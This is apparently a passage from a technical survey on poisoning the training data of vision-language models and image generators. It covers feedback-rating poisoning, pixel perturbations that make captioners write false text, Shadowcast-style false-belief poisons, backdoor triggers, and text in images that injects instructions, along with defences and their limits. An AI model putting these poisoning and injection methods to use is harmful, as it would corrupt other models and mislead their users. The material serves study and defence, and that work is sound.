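Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a reference model. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and z₀ is a baseline. An upvote therefore pushes the model to make that response more probable than the reference model does.

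The main dataset had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. Before training, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added "What is a Wag?" to the end of each poisoned prompt. Its score on a small test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine capability check would not have revealed the attack.

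Hillel and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, using false financial headlines. About 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, against 34% without any poison. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. They hypothesize that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and mostly doesn't push back. If so, a provider can't count on a large volume of honest ratings to offset a few hundred dishonest ones.

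These figures come from two-option questions, and the attack did much worse when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where the standard 200 poisoned examples made the model switch off a security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new. They also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and call the effects comparable, but the figures were only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

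The basic mechanism should also work with images, since a VLM can learn from ratings in the same way. The attack might even be easier to hide. A prompt about flipping a coin stands out in a log, as does the false claim it has to contain. If altered pixels steered the model towards the false answer, the typed question could be ordinary. *DPOison-VL*, described earlier, has already poisoned a VLM's preference data through the images, although every annotator's mark was correct.

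However, these numbers don't carry over to VLMs. Hillel and colleagues asked about the same subject in training and testing, whereas a VLM would have to apply a false claim about one photograph to other photographs of the same thing. It is unknown whether 100 ratings would be enough for that. VLMs mostly describe pictures in their own words, so the weak open-ended results are a reason to expect that they would need more.

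### Pictures that people alter to protect themselves

Some people add invisible perturbations to pictures for reasons other than poisoning an instruction dataset. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that artists and publishers could use to deter companies that scrape their work despite opt-out requests. It targets text-to-image models. A picture of a car still looks like a car to a person, but the image generator represents it with features that resemble a cow's. In tests, training on 50 such pictures made SDXL, a widely used image generator, highly likely to draw cows when asked for cars.

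A small number of pictures is enough because any one subject makes up little of the training data. In a collection of 600 million image-text pairs, Shan and colleagues found that more than 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the pairs. An attacker only has to outweigh the clean pictures of the chosen subject and closely related subjects. This resembles Hillel and colleagues' explanation for why dilution fails, though for a different kind of model. As with the statue photo, the effect on a VLM would depend on its encoder.

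*DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for private photos that targets VLMs. It addresses the case where someone collects another person's photos from social media, adds descriptions with names and relationships, and fine-tunes a VLM on them. Anyone can then show the model a new photo of that person and ask who it is.

To prevent this, the photo's owner alters it before posting. The method computes the vectors z that the VLM's encoder and connector produce for the original, then adjusts the pixels to move the new vectors away from z and towards −z. A VLM fine-tuned on such photos should learn to link the name to the shifted vectors, which clean photos of the same person don't produce. During the optimisation, the method randomly blurs, crops and resizes the photo and adds noise to it, so that the protection survives ordinary processing. Miao and colleagues report that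 it works across several VLMs.

Like the meal photo, a protected photo looks normal and has a true description. But its vectors only point away from what it shows, while the meal photo's vectors point to junk food. A check for mismatches between pixels and vectors may flag both.

Someone might save an artwork or a friend's photo that carries one of these perturbations, upload it to a chatbot and ask a question about it. The uploader may not know about the perturbation, and the artist or friend who does know never sent the picture to the chatbot. The picture may still distort what the model learns, even though nobody has attacked the provider's dataset. Cheruvu and colleagues allow for incidental poisoning, with no adversary, but their example is toxic talk on web forums. Nightshade is harder to classify because its users want to damage models, but only those whose developers take their pictures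 without permission.

A developer would probably want to leave a record with a perturbed image out of the dataset whatever the motive for altering the image, but the motive matters when the provider decides how to treat the uploader. A provider that treats every perturbation as an attack would end up suspending people for uploading pictures that someone else had protected. If tools that protect pictures this way become popular, most of the perturbed images in a log could have been altered by people with no interest in the model.

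### What a provider can do with account histories

Unlike a web scraper, a provider can check data by account. It can see, for example, that one account sent forty photos of lunches in an afternoon and upvoted every answer that praised them. It can also limit how many records each account contributes to a training run. If an attack needed 100 poisoned ratings and the limit were five per account, the attacker would need 20 accounts that look unrelated. A scraper can't set an equivalent limit, because one person can post pictures on many websites under many names.

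Under such a limit, an attacker would need to create more accounts, which providers already have some means to police. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), the company may ask users to confirm their identity. OpenAI doesn't release the phone number of a consumer account for reuse if it disabled the account for a violation. Signed-out conversations may have no account to apply the limit to, so a provider could reasonably leave them out of training.

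The providers also separate the data from the user's account at some point. Anthropic removes the user ID "before any review", according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, and doesn't combine feedback with a user's other conversations. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. A provider can still apply a limit per account if it does so before this step, or if it replaces each user's ID with a consistent random code. The policies don't describe either measure. Without one of them, a reviewer who found the meal photo in the training data would have no direct way to find the same person's other uploads.

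## Images that make a captioner write the wrong text

Developers often run pictures from chatbot users or websites through a captioner before training on them. Adversarial mislabelling poisons the data at this step. Wu and colleagues made the statue photo to test this attack, and they traced its effects from the altered pixels to the damage in a trained model.

### How the statue photo works

The attacker begins with a photo of a statue and a photo of a cat. A program then adjusts the statue photo's pixels in small steps, each of which brings the vectors from the captioner's vision encoder closer to those of the cat photo. In symbols, it looks for the pixel change δ that minimises

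distance(F(x_statue + δ), F(x_cat)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where F is the captioner's vision encoder and ε is the perturbation budget. The cat photo serves only as a target for the vectors, and the finished picture still shows a statue.

The formula contains no words because the attacker doesn't need to choose any. The captioner's language model receives vectors like those of a cat photo, so it describes a cat. The description is fluent because the attack doesn't impair the model's ability to write. It is also detailed because the target is a real photograph, and its vectors encode the surroundings as well as the animal. If the cat was asleep on a blue sofa, the caption may well mention the sofa. Wu and colleagues preferred this method to one that aims at a target sentence because it misled captioners more strongly. They add that its detailed captions get past filters that discard vague ones.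 The captions averaged about 120 characters, about as long as those for untouched pictures.

Extra reasoning doesn't seem to correct the mistake. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar attack on commercial VLMs with their reasoning modes off and on. Against GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 44.5% of images with reasoning off and 46.1% with it on. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 76.8% and 74.0%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the visual evidence before any reasoning begins.

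Attacks on captioners are older than VLMs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, describe theirs as the first. They started from the words. For a picture x and a chosen caption, they minimised

c · loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖²

where the loss falls as the captioner comes to prefer the chosen words, the second term keeps the pixel change small, and c sets the balance between the two. They tried this on 1,000 photos with Show-and-Tell, a captioner that joined an image classifier to a small language network. In 95.8% of cases, it wrote the chosen sentence word for word. For example, a photo of a stop sign got a caption about a teddy bear on a bed.

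Chen and colleagues also tried altering pictures so that the classifier alone gave a wrong label. This worked every time, but the captions mentioned the wrong object, or even its broader category, in at most 34.5% of cases. A classifier's label can probably change without its internal vectors resembling those of a real picture of the target. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by targeting the vectors directly. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also attacks only the vision encoder, and it makes VLMs describe a tank as an ambulance.

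### Re-captioning as a repair and as the source of the poison

Re-captioning affects each kind of poison differently. The table follows Wu and colleagues' examples, in which the attacker wants an image generator to draw statues when someone asks for a cat.

| Poison | Picture and text that the attacker plants | What the captioner writes | Result | What the attacker must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
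| Dirty-label | An ordinary statue, with the caption "cat" | A description of a statue | Re-captioning repairs the record | Nothing about any model |
| Clean-label | A cat, with hidden statue features in its pixels | A description of a cat | The poison survives | How the model being trained represents images |
| Adversarial mislabelling | A statue, with hidden cat features in its pixels | A description of a cat | Re-captioning creates the poison | How the captioner represents images |

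The last column explains much of the attack's appeal. Clean-label poisons computed for one image generator are likely to have little effect on another, and an attacker may not know which one a company is about to train. By contrast, most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed used captioners that anyone can download. Once the captioner writes the false text, the record works like a dirty-label poison, which doesn't depend on the design of the model trained on it. An attacker who fools one popular captioner can therefore affect many models.

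The clean-label row is correct for poisons aimed at image generators. The meal photo can be an exception, because the captioner may use the same vision encoder that the photo targets.

### How often captioners made the mistake

Wu and colleagues attacked LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, three open captioners that people have used to write training data. They took pictures from LAION Aesthetics, which was scraped from the web, and Photo-Concept-Bucket, which consists largely of high-resolution photographs. Each collection has more than 500,000 images. They chose 25 pairs, such as statue and cat, from the 100 most common subjects in each collection.

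An attack counted as a success only if the caption named the target subject, left out the real one, and had a higher CLIP score with the target picture than with the original. On average, attacks succeeded on 72% of the LAION pictures and 91% of the Photo-Concept-Bucket pictures. Success rates for the three captioners differed by only a few percentage points on each collection. Wu and colleagues suggest that LAION pictures are harder to alter because many show a single object on an almost blank background, which leaves less detail to hide a change in.

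When the attack worked, it usually worked completely. The false captions fitted the target picture at least 90% as well as that picture's own caption did, measured by CLIP score. Few captions mixed cat and statue, which would have given a reviewer a clue.

The captioning prompt hardly mattered. Wu and colleagues gave CogVLM five prompts, including one that asked for as few words as possible, one that asked for the most detailed caption, and one that told it to describe only what it saw. With every prompt, the captions fitted the target picture 94% to 98% as well as the picture's own caption did. So a developer can't expect to avoid the attack by asking for longer descriptions or for only what is visible.

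Perturbation budgets below the default of 16/255 worked less often. At 2/255, the captions that did go wrong matched the target only about 60% as well as the target's own caption did. Raising the budget above 16/255 added little.

### What the false captions did to a trained model

Wu and colleagues then trained text-to-image models on the mislabelled pictures. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image generator, on 12,500 image-caption pairs, poisoning 25 subjects at once. They asked the fine-tuned model for pictures of each subject and had CLIP sort these into the 100 common subjects. The poisoning success rate is the share of pictures that CLIP placed under a subject other than the one requested.

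| Mislabelled pictures per subject | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning success rate | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

The measure isn't perfect, since CLIP marked 9% of the unpoisoned model's pictures in the first column as wrong. It also counts any wrong subject, so the 95% may include supposed cats that were neither cats nor statues, although Wu and colleagues observed that the pictures often showed the subject the attacker chose.

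A few dozen pictures per subject add up because the experiment poisoned 25 subjects together. At 125 pictures each, there are 3,125 poisoned records, a quarter of the fine-tuning set. A more realistic test used about 500,000 pairs to train an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch. With 500 mislabelled pictures for each of the 25 subjects, or about 2.5% of the data, the success rate was 97%. This test was run only once because training took ten days.

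The fine-tuning experiments used only poisoned pictures that had already fooled the captioner. A real attacker wouldn't know which pictures had worked and would have to send more, though not many more. At the success rates above, getting 125 mislabelled pictures would take about 137 attempts with photographs like those in Photo-Concept-Bucket, or about 174 with pictures like those in LAION.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues also trained on unaltered copies of the same pictures with captions swapped by hand. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, these mislabelled pictures did better than the altered ones, at 95% against 85%. On two larger generators, SDXL and FLUX, the two kinds were about equal, at 93% or more. Wu and colleagues think the altered pixels produce a higher training loss, which forces larger changes to the model's weights.

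All of this damage was in image generators. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding test for VLMs, in which altered images mislead a captioner and another VLM then trains on its captions. The closest experiment is in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, but there the attacker supplies the captions and doesn't need to fool a captioner.

Such a test might well give weaker results. A VLM with the captioner's own encoder would probably learn little that is false. Even an unrelated encoder might respond partly to the perturbation and produce somewhat cat-like vectors. The VLM would then assign the word "cat" a higher probability, so the loss would be lower. Altered pixels had an advantage over hand-swapped captions in image generators, but they could therefore be at a disadvantage in VLMs.

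However, a generator that expands each caption into several questions and answers would multiply the mistake.

### Commercial captioners

The results so far are for attackers who have the captioner's weights. Against unfamiliar captioners, the basic attack succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts, because the pixel changes fitted one encoder too closely. Wu and colleagues therefore optimised the pixels against eight public encoders at once, on the theory that a change that fools all eight will often fool an unknown one.

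Wu and colleagues tried these pictures on two paid captioning services. Microsoft's Azure AI mislabelled 42% and Google's Vertex AI 45%, though the false captions were somewhat less exact than those from the open captioners. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the successful pictures and their captions, again with 125 per subject. The poisoning success rate was 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's.

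An attacker can test pictures on a paid captioning service before releasing them and keep the ones that work. Wu and colleagues needed about five queries per picture, and the services charged $0.60 (Microsoft) and $1.50 (Google) per 1,000 captions. An attacker would have to test roughly 300 pictures to get 125 that work, which would cost about one dollar at Microsoft or two at Google, not counting the computation to make the pictures. The services could watch for suspicious queries, but existing detectors are designed to catch the thousands of similar queries that older attacks needed for each picture. Wu and colleagues reported their findings to both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

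General-purpose VLMs are now the obvious choice for writing detailed captions, and newer attacks work on those too. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) match the vectors for parts of the picture as well as for the whole. They also vary brightness and colour while computing the change to the picture, so that it depends less on any one encoder. In August 2026, they tried 1,000 altered pictures on each of five commercial models and asked for descriptions of up to 25 words. The attack succeeded on 55.7% of pictures with GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

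These rates aren't directly comparable with the 42% and 45% from the captioning services, because Jia and colleagues used a looser test than Wu and colleagues' three tests. They had another model, GPT-4o, score how closely the description of the altered picture matched the description of the target picture, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as success. The average score across the five models was 0.54, so many descriptions must have matched the target only in part.

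Some attacks stop working on newer models. Yuan and colleagues retested SSA-CWA, an optimisation technique that Wu and colleagues had used against the commercial services, and it failed on all 100 pictures with each of six newer commercial models. The retest didn't exactly repeat the earlier attack, but it suggests that the pictures from 2025 might not fool a captioner from 2026. Attackers have replaced their methods quickly, though. On GPT-5.4, Yuan and colleagues' method had a success rate of 44.5%, and Jia and colleagues' later one reached 67.2% with the same pixel budget and a similar test. Newer models also aren't always harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

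None of the 2026 experiments trained a model on the false descriptions. They show that current captioners make the mistake, but not how much harm it would do.

### One pattern for every picture

All of these attacks require a separate change for each picture. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) instead uses a single pattern for each target word, which can go on any picture. The pattern covers squares of 16 by 16 pixels, placed where the captioner's attention tends to be strongest. Parekh computed each pattern from 20 photos and tested it on 50 unrelated ones. With seven of the picture's 577 squares altered, about 1.2% of its area, the captioner wrote the target word 94% to 96% of the time. With three squares, the rate was only around 50%.

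The targets included insults and slang that keyword filters often miss, so searching captions for banned words wouldn't catch all of them.

The attacker needs the captioner's weights, and Parekh tested only BLIP, a captioner from 2022. The method doesn't limit how much it changes the pixels inside the squares, so a person could probably notice them. Reusing one pattern would save an attacker work, but it would leave the same marks in the same places on every poisoned picture, and a developer could look for those marks by comparing pictures.

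### Words inside the picture

An attacker can also steer a captioner without any computation by putting readable words in the picture. A sign with the word "cat" in front of the statue might be enough. *QuISE* (2026) explains that VLMs tend to treat text in an image as evidence about the scene. It traces this finding to 2021, when researchers showed that a misleading written label could make CLIP classify an object as whatever was written on the label.

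Text in an image can also act as an instruction. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers overlaid a photo of a tiger with text such as "Do not describe the image" and asked a range of VLMs what the picture showed. Larger models generally followed the embedded text better, so switching to a stronger captioner could make this attack easier.

The captioning prompt matters more here than it did for hidden pixel changes. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) compares its method with an older attack that writes an instruction into the image. For the older attack, the researchers kept a prompt that asks for "the content and text in the image", because otherwise the model might not read the words. Developers of VLM training data often have good reason to use such a prompt,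 because they are teaching the model to read text in images.

Written words are easier to find than a pixel perturbation because a reviewer can see them, and a developer can run text-recognition software over the images and search the output for instructions addressed to a model. False labels are harder to distinguish from legitimate text. For example, an unaltered photo of a pub called The Black Cat can contain the word "cat" without showing a cat.

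Cleaning the picture is unlikely to remove words that a person can read. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an attack that chooses text to suit the scene and still works after someone prints and rephotographs the picture.

### Cleaning images before captioning

Artists may start using adversarial mislabelling as they use Nightshade. Wu and colleagues have published their code and plan to release Hemlock, a tool for artists.

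Discarding suspicious pictures doesn't work well. Wu and colleagues tried a CLIP-based model that scores image quality, since perturbed pictures are often of poor quality. At a threshold that also removed 5% of the clean pictures, it removed only 6% of the poisons, and it did no better when they doubled the perturbation limit to 32/255. Filters that check only the caption do even worse.

Another option is to keep every picture but disrupt the perturbation before captioning. Wu and colleagues compressed the pictures as JPEGs, blurred them or added random noise. They tested each treatment against the basic attack and against an adapted one, in which the attacker simulates JPEG compression while computing the pixel change. They used CogVLM as the captioner and the four pairs of subjects on which the attack had worked best.

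| Treatment before captioning | Basic attack: pictures mislabelled | Basic attack: poisoning success | Adapted attack: pictures mislabelled | Adapted attack: poisoning success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

JPEG compression stopped the basic attack completely but barely affected the adapted one. In the noise test, if 26% of the 125 pictures for each subject still fool the captioner, about 33 poisons remain. The earlier experiment reached the same 58% success rate with 25, so a treatment can defeat three quarters of the poisons and still leave a model that usually draws the wrong thing.

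An attacker may not have to plan for compression. Wu and colleagues optimised pictures against eight encoders without preparing them for compression, and 77% were still mislabelled afterwards. Jia and colleagues tested 100 pictures on each of six commercial models, and their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on untreated pictures and 80.3% after JPEG compression. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the success rate to 60.5%, and DISCO, a trained purifier, reduced it to 58.7%. JPEG compression therefore seems to protect mainly against an attacker who has tuned a picture to one known captioner and hasn't thought about compression.

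Diffusion-based purification is a much stronger defense. It adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, which should also remove the perturbation. Wu and colleagues applied one such method, DiffPure, to pictures from the adapted attack, and only 1.7% still made the captioner write the wrong text.

Purifying the pictures removed detail and made their captions worse. The average CLIP score between the captions and the original pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers commonly discard pairs that score below 0.2, which would remove more than a quarter of the dataset. Wu and colleagues also trained an image generator on captions of purified pictures and found that its output was substantially worse.

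Purification is also slow. Purifying 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one Titan RTX, an older graphics card, or about 45 seconds per picture. At that speed, the 17.3 million images in *FineVision* would take one card about 25 years, or a thousand cards nine days. A large company could manage that, and newer hardware would be faster, so the loss of detail is probably the bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues used a purifier trained on ImageNet, a collection made for image classification, so one trained for this purpose might lose less detail.

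Wu and colleagues clean a picture only for the captioner, then pair the new caption with the original picture. This is sensible for training an image generator, since the perturbation targets the captioner, but it can create a problem for a VLM that uses the captioner's encoder. The captioner correctly describes the cleaned picture of the statue, but the training record pairs that description with the original pixels, which still produce cat-like vectors. This is the same kind of poison as the meal photo, and it could teach the VLM to call cats statues. No one seems to have tested this, but a developer could avoid it by using the cleaned picture for training as well as captioning, though some detail would be lost.

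A developer could also caption each picture before and after cleaning it. If the caption changes from a cat to a statue, somebody has probably altered the picture, and that contributor's other pictures are worth checking more closely. This would double the cost of captioning and miss any perturbation that survives the cleaning.

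## Why filters that read only the text miss poisons in the pixels

Text takes much less storage and computation than images, so many checks on a dataset work on the text alone. A keyword filter removes every record that contains a word from a list, such as an insult. A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that each text is offensive, and the developer discards texts above some cutoff. A duplicate filter removes texts that repeat another text exactly or almost exactly. Developers can also ask a language model to rate each question and answer for quality. *FineVision* scored relevance and formatting this way.

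Another filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₖ log p(tₖ | t₁ … tₖ₋₁))

If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Garbled text can have a perplexity in the thousands, so developers discard the texts with the highest perplexity.

These filters remove a lot of bad data, and they can stop a careless attacker. A quality rating would probably reject the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection", which *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* taught a captioner to write. But the answer that accompanies the meal photo should pass every filter. It is relevant, grammatical and true, and it contains no insults. A language model wrote the final version, so another language model should predict it easily. It describes one particular table, so it doesn't duplicate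 another example.

### The argument in three premises

A stricter filter of the same kind would do no better, for reasons that don't depend on how clever the filter is:

1. The filter's decision depends only on the text.
2. The text of the poisoned examples has the same distribution as honest text about the same subject.
3. The harm reaches the model through the image's vectors, so the text can be entirely honest.

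Let A be the set of all texts that the filter would remove. Then

recall = P(text in A | poisoned) = P(text in A | honest, same subject)

and the last quantity is the filter's false positive rate on honest text about that subject. If the filter removes 5% of honest descriptions of healthy meals, it should remove about 5% of the poisons that describe healthy meals. Out of 50 poisons, that is 2.5. An attacker who wanted 50 to survive would only have to plant 53.

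The calculation uses only the first two premises. The premise about the image's vectors explains how an attack can still work when its text is accurate. An attacker poisoning a text-only model has to put the harmful content in the text, and Xu and colleagues point out that people can find such poisons by reading them.

The relevant false positive rate is the one for the poisoned subject, which may differ from the overall rate. Suppose a quality filter removes 5% of all clean text but 20% of clean text about healthy food, because it flags nutrition claims as advertising. It would then catch 10 of the 50 poisons but also discard a fifth of the clean examples about healthy food, which is no better than deleting records on that subject at random.

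Stacking several text filters doesn't solve this problem, because the combined filter still depends only on the text. To reduce 50 poisons to 30, it would have to discard 40% of the honest text about the subject, and 30 poisons can still do considerable damage.

In practice, the two distributions will differ. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. Recall can be at most the false positive rate plus d. With a false positive rate of 5% and d = 0.1, even the best text filter could catch at most 15% of the poisons, or 7 or 8 out of 50. The more closely the attacker's text imitates honest text, the fewer poisons a text filter can catch at a given false positive rate.

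### How Shadowcast writes honest text

*Shadowcast* comes close to meeting all three premises. Xu and colleagues used it to teach four false associations. Two were wrong labels, calling Donald Trump "Joe Biden" and calling a car's check-engine light a low-fuel light. The other two were the false claims that junk food is nutritious and that playing video games is good for children's physical health.

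Each poison starts with a real picture of what the attacker wants the model to describe. For the meal photo, this is a healthy meal from an image search. LLaVA-1.5 first described the unaltered image, which kept the text close to what the picture showed. But a plain description might list the tomatoes and the sandwich without mentioning health, and a model trained on it wouldn't learn to praise burgers. So Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the description and told it to mention "healthy food", explain why the food was healthy and, where appropriate, bring in protein, amino acids, vitamins, fibre and minerals.

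The instruction for the wrong labels was only to mention "Joe Biden" or "low fuel light", but the texts still follow their pictures closely. For example, the text for a picture of Biden in an old-fashioned military uniform with a sword describes the costume and compares him to Napoleon.

Xu and colleagues altered the pixels in a separate step. They paired each picture of the wanted subject with a random picture of the subject they wanted the model to misdescribe, such as a burger. They then moved the first picture's vectors towards the second's with the same kind of calculation that produces the statue photo. They used 2,000 small steps and changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. This took an average of 86 seconds per picture on one workstation graphics card, so 50 poisons would take a little over an hour.

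The attacker doesn't use the text to compute the pixels, so they can rewrite it as often as necessary to get it past a filter without recomputing them, as long as the text still expresses the idea they want the model to learn.

### What 50 poisons did

Xu and colleagues mixed 5 to 200 poisons into 3,500 clean image descriptions and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture. They tested each model on 200 new pictures of the misdescribed subject. With 30 poisons, less than 1% of the data, the wrong-label attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, the model called Trump "Biden" in over 95% of cases and misread the engine light in over 80%.

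GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer made the false claim, and it agreed with human evaluators 99% of the time. The junk-food and video-game attacks also worked, though even the clean model often praised video games. Scores on two standard visual question-answering tests barely changed, so an ordinary check of the model's ability wouldn't have revealed that the training data was poisoned.

In these attacks, the attacker knew the model's encoder. Xu and colleagues also made poisons with two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and used them against LLaVA-1.5. The models differ in their encoders, connectors and language model weights. The attacks generally still worked, but less well. Adding more poisons increased their success except in the junk-food task with poisons from MiniGPT-v2, so the meal photo may be less dangerous than the other examples when the attacker doesn't know the encoder.

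Changing the encoder used to make the poisons changes only the pixels, so the text is equally hard to filter in either setting. However, Xu and colleagues didn't test any filters and left defences for future work.

### A caption-quality filter on false captions

The argument also applies to the statue photo, but its caption has to resemble honest text about cats, because it names a cat even though a person sees a statue. It does so easily, since the same captioner writes both the false caption and the honest captions of real cats, from similar vectors.

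Wu and colleagues tested a caption-quality filter on mislabelled pictures in their work on text-to-image training. They scored each caption with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts, in this case a collection of high-quality captions. At a threshold that removed 5% of the clean captions, the filter removed 1% of the poisons, or about one of the 125 mislabelled pictures they planted for each subject.

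Deleting captions at random would have caught 5%. The filter may have done worse than chance because the false captions were especially typical. Wu and colleagues chose target pictures that CLIP matched to their subject with more than 99% confidence, so a caption based on one probably describes a very ordinary cat. A filter designed to remove strange or clumsy text will tend to keep such a caption.

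Attackers can try to make text typical even when they don't alter any pixels. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacked the training of CLIP by pairing pictures of one class of object with texts about another, choosing texts whose incidental details also suited the false class. To find them, the method removed a few words at a time from each honest caption to separate the background from the words that name the object, then ranked the captions by how well the background fitted the class. For a boat, a caption that mentions a harbour would rank above one that mentions a car park.

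In a collection of about a million captions, more than half of the classes in ImageNet, a standard set of object categories, had fewer than the 30 suitable captions needed for an attack. Yao and colleagues therefore generated more with a model, and reached a success rate of up to 95.8%.

Each of these texts is plausible by itself and false only when paired with its image. A text filter can therefore fail even without any hidden perturbation, as long as the text alone is harmless. However, the generated texts clustered more tightly around the centre of their class than the originals did. If real captions are more varied, a defender might be able to detect text that is too typical, although removing such text would also remove many ordinary captions.

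### Poisons that have to repeat a phrase

Some attacks can't use text that looks entirely honest because they need a particular phrase. To test for this, Li and colleagues, whose filter TraceGuard compares examples across a whole dataset, measured how often short pieces of text recur. For each record i, they took

frequency(i) = the largest share of the dataset that contains any one phrase from text i

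and flagged the records with the highest values. They also measured text density, which is based on how close a text's vector is to those of its nearest neighbours. The table gives the recall of each measure at a 5% false positive rate, so a filter that deleted records at random would score 5%. Two of the five attacks were on models that match or retrieve images and text, not on VLMs.

| Attack | Model in training | What the poisons teach | Recall, phrase frequency | Recall, text density |
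| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Image retrieval | The attacker's result when the text contains a chosen everyday word | 100% | 3% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | VLM | A fixed phrase when the picture shows a chosen object | 58% | 4% |
| BadCLIP | Image-text matching | A link between a visual trigger and a target text | 28% | 5% |
| Shadowcast | VLM | A false description of one subject | 2% | 0% |
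| MP-Nav | VLM | A false description of one subject, with pictures chosen for a stronger effect | 0% | 0% |

A filter that looks for repeated phrases catches an attacker's phrase only if it is common enough. Each record's score depends on its most common phrase, so ordinary wording can hide the attacker's. Suppose an attacker plants a slogan in 50 of 3,550 records, or 1.4%. A stock opening like "The image shows" might appear in a third of the dataset, and the records with the slogan would then look no different from the rest. Searching for phrases that are unusually common compared with ordinary English might catch slogans better, but it would also flag an honest captioner's stock phrases.

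Shadowcast scored below 5% even though the paraphrasing instructions for the meal photo asked for "healthy food" every time. However, Li and colleagues found that the most common phrases in its texts were typically rarer than those in clean text, possibly because GPT-3.5 had reworded the stock openings. A filter that removed texts with unusually rare phrasing might therefore catch some of these poisons. But an attacker could avoid this by asking the paraphraser to imitate the dataset's style, and the filter would also remove texts from honest contributors who write differently from everyone else.

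Whether an attack has to leave a repeated phrase depends on its goal:

- If the attacker wants the model to produce an exact string, such as a slogan or a web address, the string has to appear in the training answers. Honest text may never contain it, which makes this the easiest case for a text filter.
- If a word in the user's question is the trigger, the word has to recur in the poisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, chose words that people use anyway, so that ordinary questions set off the backdoor. Honest records contain the word too, and the trace is an excess of it.
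- If the attacker wants a wrong label, the name has to recur, but every honest picture of Joe Biden comes with the same name. Fifty extra Bidens might stand out among 3,500 general descriptions, but not in a collection of millions.
- If the attacker wants a false claim, no phrase has to recur. Xu and colleagues counted "The food is good for health" as a success, since the model only had to express the idea. Training answers can vary in the same way.

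An attacker who needs the model to learn a link to a particular text may still be able to vary its wording. Li and colleagues tested this against TraceGuard, a filter that uses both images and text. When they spread two alternative wordings across the poisons of the text-guided backdoor, TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% to 12.7%. Without any filter, the varied attack succeeded about 34% of the time, against 26% for the original, though the results differed widely between training runs. With eight wordings, its success fell to about 12%, so too much variety may have weakened the attack. On two other attacks, varying the wording didn't reduce recall, because TraceGuard could also use relationships between images and texts.

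### Comparing the text with a second caption

A developer can make the filter's decision depend on the image as well as the text. One way is to have a second captioner describe each picture and compare its caption with the text in the record. The filter still compares only text, but the new caption depends on the pixels.

Checking captions against a second captioner works well on an ordinary dirty-label poison, because the second captioner's "statue" contradicts the record's "cat". The statue photo is harder to catch because its perturbation may fool the second captioner too. Wu and colleagues designed pictures to fool eight public encoders, then tried them on three captioners they hadn't targeted directly. The pictures fooled LLaVA 73% of the time, BLIP-3 81% and CogVLM 19%. Wu and colleagues suggest that CogVLM resisted because its encoder is newer and differs more from the public ones.

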